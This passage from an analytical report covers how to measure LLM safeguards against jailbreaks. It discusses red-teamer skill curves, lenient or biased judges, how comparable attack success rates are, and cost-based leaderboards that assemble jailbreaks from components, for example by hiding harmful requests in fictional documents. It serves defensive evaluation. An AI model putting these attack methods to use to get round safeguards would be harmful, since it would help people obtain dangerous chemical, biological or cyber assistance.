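They then used this to forecast human red-teamers' success, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. The formula predicts that such a person would succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, 31% against a target that matches the person's own score, and 11% against a target that scores 95%. Human testers whose skill stays the same would therefore succeed less often as models improve, even if the safeguards got no better.

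No people took part in the study, however, and its weakest step is generalizing from models to people. It uses an exam score as a proxy for the ability to manipulate a model, and it derives the curve from four fixed methods. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people learn throughout their lives and reuse an exploit across requests, which the study's attackers mostly didn't do. People are also more effective attackers as a group than individually, as the contest with 29 scenarios showed.

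Targets don't always follow the curve either. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, probably because of heavy safety training, and the middle estimate excludes them. A newer attack method can also move the whole curve. The general direction is believable and matches Google DeepMind's finding that stronger attackers succeed more often at prompt injection, but the percentages for human testers are closer to guesses.

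If the direction is right, human testers' failure to find a jailbreak will become weaker evidence of robustness over time. Testers may fail because the model detects their attempts, while an attacker using a more capable model may succeed. Among the attacker models in the study, success correlated most strongly with scores in subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with scores in science and technology. This is only a correlation among models, but it is a reason not to choose human testers for technical knowledge alone.

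### Successes that would not help anyone

The errors discussed so far mostly make systems look safer than they are. Lenient judges make them look less safe by counting useless answers as successful attacks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, describe a published attack that only translated requests into Scots Gaelic and supposedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. When they tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vague or incoherent.

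Souly's team had five people rate 1,361 answers to jailbreak prompts from 0 (useless to an attacker) to 1 (fully harmful), and compared the ratings with those of automatic judges. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases scored answers 0.48 too high on average, and tended to rank less useful jailbreaks above more useful ones. Some judges that used a language model scored 0.15 to 0.35 too high. Two newer ones, from HarmBench and from Souly's own team, were almost unbiased, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.16 too low.

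Part of the reason is that jailbreaks often make a model less competent, because the disguise that gets a request past the safeguards also makes the task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with difficult science questions. The model answered 74% correctly when asked normally, but only 32% and 49% under two jailbreaks that had worked against their older classifiers. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find others that impair the model less.

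Judging errors affected Anthropic's own tests in both directions. In the bounty programme, the most successful participants mainly exploited the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that earned points through volume. Sharma and colleagues therefore think the grading greatly overstated the usefulness of many high-scoring answers. In the demo, by contrast, the automatic grader sometimes refused to grade an answer. Anthropic calculated that a corrected grader would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes, and re-graded the submissions of the two participants who had come closest to finishing.

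*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) points out that false alarms become a serious problem when an attacker makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 1,000 attempts at a request have a 63% chance of producing at least one false success, even if the model never gives any harmful help. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every answer their judge flagged. Panfilov's team relied on an automatic judge for 25 attempts per request, which makes false successes more likely than if they had checked the flagged answers by hand, but much less likely than with 1,000 attempts.

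Two judges can also rank systems' safety differently. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million answers. The resulting attack success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models, even though the models in that comparison all derived from the same one. This gap is larger than the difference many papers report between a good defence and a bad one, though it doesn't show which judge was right.

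### Comparing one result with another

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates would be meaningless even with a perfect judge. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares how many patients survive two years on a new drug with how many survive three years on the old one. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two numbers measure different things.

One paper presented a new jailbreak as better than an older one, with a success rate of 89% against 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 tries at each request, while the older one was scored on a single try with its final prompt. The new method may still be better, but those two figures can't show it.

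Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming results can be meaningfully compared only if each tester defines what counts as success, which population of harmful requests the test represents and under what conditions the attacker works, and then takes measurements that match those definitions. In one benchmark, ten requests were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were harmless, so the success rate of over 80% that the benchmark's developers reported for that category is weak evidence about safety.

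Small samples add statistical noise. If a jailbreak works on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%, according to Beyer and colleagues. They note that the real uncertainty is greater because real-world requests differ from those in a benchmark.

The results of Anthropic's bounty programme and public demo aren't comparable, because the two used different questions, different versions of the classifiers and different incentives. Going from no universal jailbreak to one therefore doesn't show that the system had become weaker. The choice of questions alone could matter a great deal. In the bounty programme, only four reports contained answers to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained answers to the easiest. The later tests by Cunningham's team are more comparable with one another because they share a definition of a high-risk jailbreak.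 But Anthropic changed both the payments and the questions for the two-stage system, and harder questions or less attractive payments would also have lowered the number of jailbreaks people found.

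## How to test and report resistance to well-resourced attackers

A safeguard that stops an attacker who has an afternoon may not stop one who has a month, so a test has to start by specifying the attacker's time and other resources. For passwords, how many guesses an attacker can make depends mainly on whether they guess online, where the login page can lock an account after a few failures, or offline against a stolen file, where nobody can see or limit the guesses. A password that survives ten online guesses may be cracked within a second offline.

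### Online and offline attacks on a model

A hosted model corresponds to the login page, since people can use it only through the developer's service. The developer can monitor prompts and ban users who send suspicious ones. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists monitoring and access control as the two current safeguards at this level.

A ban is weaker than a lockout because it applies to the attacker's own account, which the attacker can replace by opening a new one. A lockout applies to the victim's account, so opening new accounts doesn't get around it. Suppose a service bans an account after 20 blocked prompts. A search that produces 2,000 blocked prompts then needs 100 accounts, so the ban makes the search slower and more expensive but doesn't end it.

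A model with open weights is the closest counterpart of a stolen password file. The attacker can run it privately, without monitoring or bans, and can also interfere directly with how it produces an answer. The safeguards of such models can be very weak even when the models look safe. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that this open-weight model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but on up to 99.4% under a single fixed attack.

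An attacker targeting a hosted model can also practise on a similar one, such as an open model, and send only the finished jailbreak to the real service. The developer then sees a handful of suspicious prompts instead of thousands.

A password guessed offline from a stolen file will also work on the login page unless the user has changed it, but a jailbreak that works on a stand-in may fail on the target, which often has classifiers that the stand-in lacks. In the JBDistill experiments, attacks often carried over from small models to others. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), however, found in *AI Security Leaderboard* that some techniques helped across models and kinds of harm while others helped in only some cases. An attacker can practise on a stand-in without limit but still has to test the result on the monitored service, so a tester should count the two kinds of query separately.

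### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness by how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI tested four hosted models in June and July 2026.

Timm's team collected 67 jailbreak components from research papers, code repositories and online communities, and added a few of their own. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a fictional document. The rest strengthen the attack, disguise its text or follow up on the model's first answer. The team mostly adapted public material instead of copying it, because developers tend to block the exact wording of well-known prompts. The components combine into more than 100 million possible jailbreaks. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand.

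Each jailbreak then had to pass three rounds, separately for each model and each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. It had to work on at least half of 8 requests, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full set of 72. Timm and colleagues called a jailbreak universal if it passed in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal, of 500 expert jailbreaks | Average spend per jailbreak found at random | Modelled spend to find the first one, by domain |
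|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–206; over $14,200 for biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–581; over $14,200 for biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Over $14,200 |

The expert's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the two methods gave similar rankings of which domains were weakest, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and domain. Random search was therefore useful for finding the weakest domains, though it was a poor measure of how easily a skilled person could exploit them.

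The last two columns measure different things. The average is simply what FAR.AI spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, so the team also modelled someone who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

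This attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests and discards those that fail on more than half. The survivors are tested on 95 more, for a full test of 103 attempts. If one candidate in ten survives, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate instead of 103. In the model, the attacker needs more attempts when the successful jailbreaks are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find at random than ten different ideas.

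The choice of measure affects the headline figures. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, reports that Grok and Gemini each broke for under $300. For Gemini, that is true of the average spend but not of the modelled cost of the first jailbreak, which was at least $307 in every domain. The announcement lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but in the modelled figures cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok broke, at $206. The ranking of the models is the same under both measures. The announcement also says the $58 attack works across every domain, but the full report found no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5.

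Errors by the judges may partly explain the biology result. Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. In a sample that people had also labelled, they wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers but missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% in biology. If they missed a third of all successes, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judges may do better on the most detailed answers, and ten jailbreaks passed in biology on the older Grok 4.3, so missed successes can't fully explain the result. They matter much less for the two strongest developers. People read 100 answers from each of the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no real jailbreak.

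The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. It is the same for all 12 combinations of model and domain where no attack worked, including biology on Grok, so it reflects how much FAR.AI tested and doesn't show that Claude and GPT are equally strong. It also applies only to an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools.

F5's *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026) supports FAR.AI's ranking at both ends. F5, a security company, had Claude Fable 5 at the top of its own index in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI promised to update its ranking as new models appear, but it seems not to have published a later edition by early December 2026.

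### Why a static test sets only a floor

FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which calls for developers to use defences that keep any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks from working reliably. Other companies already run such defences in their products, so a model that fails the standard is weaker than it needs to be. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure.

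Timm and colleagues left out every attack that learns from the target's responses. They considered such attacks too expensive to run across so many jailbreaks and requests, though they expected them to be especially effective against the strongest models. Their results therefore give a minimum for what attackers can do, because someone with adaptive attacks can also use FAR.AI's methods and would find at least as many jailbreaks.

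Tests of GPT-5.5 show how far an expert can exceed that minimum. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 jailbreaks was universal against the model, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK AI Security Institute developed a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. At an assumed $500 an hour, that expert time would cost $3,000. The two tests may have been run against different safeguards, because OpenAI updated them after the Institute's finding.

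Similarly, the two models that held up in July had been jailbroken before FAR.AI tested them. According to OpenAI's system card, as relayed by the security company Penligent, the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular jailbreaks before release, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Amazon reportedly discovered the jailbreak that led to the US restrictions on Fable 5, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic had added its new classifier by the time FAR.AI tested the model.

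### Choosing the tests

A developer preparing a new model can start by testing it against public jailbreak collections, just as software engineers rerun tests for bugs they have already fixed in case a later change brings one back. Such a test would catch in minutes the sort of failure that Struppek and colleagues exposed when they reused a prompt unchanged from one DeepSeek model on the next. Passing is only weak evidence of robustness, because published prompts become less effective over time.

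Testing safeguards against common techniques is more demanding than testing them against old prompts, but still takes few resources. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new one, which checks whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index is useful for comparing many models on equal terms, but its results apply to attackers who use common techniques.

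Attacks that the developer has never seen are better evidence of resistance than familiar ones. Gray Swan publishes a record of its safety tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. Secrecy is limited when the developer hosts the model, because the prompts pass through its servers. If a tester splits a collection at random, near-copies of the same jailbreak will land in both the training and test halves, so it is safer to hold out whole techniques than individual prompts.

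One reason to **tell testers how the defence works** is Kerckhoffs's principle, that the attacker will eventually learn the design. Telling them also saves expensive hours they would otherwise spend working out what is blocking them. In the email contest described earlier, which Microsoft researchers helped run, participants knew which defences they faced. But an outsider may never learn the details, so the result can overstate what most attackers could do. It is best to test both ways, as Nasr's team did with MELON, because the difference between the results shows how much the defence relies on secrecy.

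Prize money attracts people whom a developer wouldn't know to hire. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original contest was a lawyer from Melbourne. But Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacks on AI agents take more technical skill. If nobody wins a contest, part of the reason may be that some capable attackers no longer take part.

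Contest results also depend on whether they are calculated per attempt or per person. In one set of totals on Gray Swan's tracker, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but 1,179 of the 4,508 people, or 26%, broke a model at least once.

**Expert hours.** Paid testers can keep working on a problem that a contestant would abandon as unlikely to win anything, but the time limit has to suit the task. In the study by Li's team, Scale AI's 30-minute limit was too short for the biology task.

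**Automated search.** Programs find attacks that people don't think of. Panfilov and colleagues note that human red-teamers often miss highly effective inputs that look unnatural. Programs can also search at a scale no human team could match. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated jailbreak discovery for GPT-5.6, according to Forkast. At an assumed $1 per GPU hour, that is about 50 times FAR.AI's $14,200. A developer's search is limited to the methods its staff have built into it, so it complements human testing but doesn't replace it.

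Most of the organisations that run these tests have a commercial interest in them. Gray Swan ranks models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and also helps all three companies test them before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's latest large contest. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, whose participants sign confidentiality agreements. Scale AI sells data and testing services to AI developers, and Microsoft sells products that depend on the defences it studies. These interests don't make the results wrong, but readers need to know who paid for a test, who chose the target and whether the tester could have published an embarrassing result.

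### Time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. According to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time rose from minutes to several hours, but every system tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

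The time to a first success depends partly on luck. Suppose two models are equally hard to break, discoveries come at a constant rate and each model is tested once. The second test would take at least twice as long as the first about a third of the time, but at least 40 times as long only once in 41 cases. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the Institute's result, although a different team or a new technique could still account for part of it. A single test also gives only a rough estimate of the average time. If discoveries come at a constant rate, the six hours for GPT-5.5 would be compatible with a true average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200.

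The time needed to jailbreak a model also applies only to the domain tested. For one model, Davies gives about 5 hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. The times differ because developers concentrate their effort on a few subjects. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) gives no newer figure; it measured what the models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off.

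### One safeguard, reported two ways

Suppose a developer tests a safeguard against requests for help with chemical weapons. The testers send 150,000 prompts, and 300 get a harmful answer (these numbers are invented). The developer reports an attack success rate of 0.2%, which supports only the claim that 0.2% of attempts in this test got a harmful answer.

A report can break down the same test's results by attacker and budget. The table shows how many attackers had found a universal jailbreak by the time they had spent each amount, counting an hour of a person's work as $100.

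| Attacker | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Sentence the row justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who copies 1,000 public jailbreaks | None worked | List used up | List used up | "None of these 1,000 public jailbreaks was universal." |
| Ten skilled people without details of the defence | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | "Two of ten skilled outsiders found a universal jailbreak within 100 hours." |
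| Ten equally skilled people with those details | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | "Five of ten did so when they knew the design." |
| Ten runs of an automated search with those details | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 | "Eight of ten runs of this program found one for $10,000 or less." |

Each row is a guessing curve measured in money instead of guesses. A reader can also start from a success rate and look up the cost, as with the α-work-factor for passwords. Half of the informed testers succeeded for $10,000, while the automated search reached the same success rate between $1,000 and $10,000. The first row stops early because a list of public jailbreaks, like a breached password list, eventually runs out.

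A claim about worst-case robustness should be based on results from the most successful attacker at each budget, which here is the automated search. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since eight successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 44% to 97%. The developer also has to state which version was tested, what counted as a universal jailbreak, how the answers were judged and whether the service banned accounts during the test.

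The table doesn't show how much damage a jailbreak could do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). It would be useful to add such a grade to each success in the table.

### Is worst-case testing worth the cost?

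The test in this example could cost $300,000, or about 80 times what FAR.AI spent on its random search against Grok. Many developers would object that most real attackers copy public jailbreaks, so the money would be better spent on blocking those jailbreaks. The objection has some merit. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Knight, who writes the newsletter *AI Lab*, that a major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. If he is right, bringing the weakest models up to FAR.AI's standard would do more good than another expensive test of the strongest.

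Counting the attackers of each kind is a poor way to estimate risk, because once one skilled attacker posts a universal jailbreak, those who can only copy jailbreaks can use it too until the developer responds. The few skilled attackers also include the people most able to carry out a serious attack.

Testing in stages reduces the cost. In FAR.AI's model, a quick first screen made finding a jailbreak for Grok about five to seven times cheaper, because the attacker no longer ran full tests on poor candidates. A developer can likewise save money by running the public collection first, then a FAR.AI-style random search, and paying for experts and long automated searches only if the model passes both. A developer can identify safeguards as weak as Grok 4.5's without 100 hours of expert time.

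Testers can also limit the expensive stage to the few domains where one successful attack could cause mass casualties. This stage is most worthwhile before a company releases a model's weights, because the company can't fix downloaded copies.
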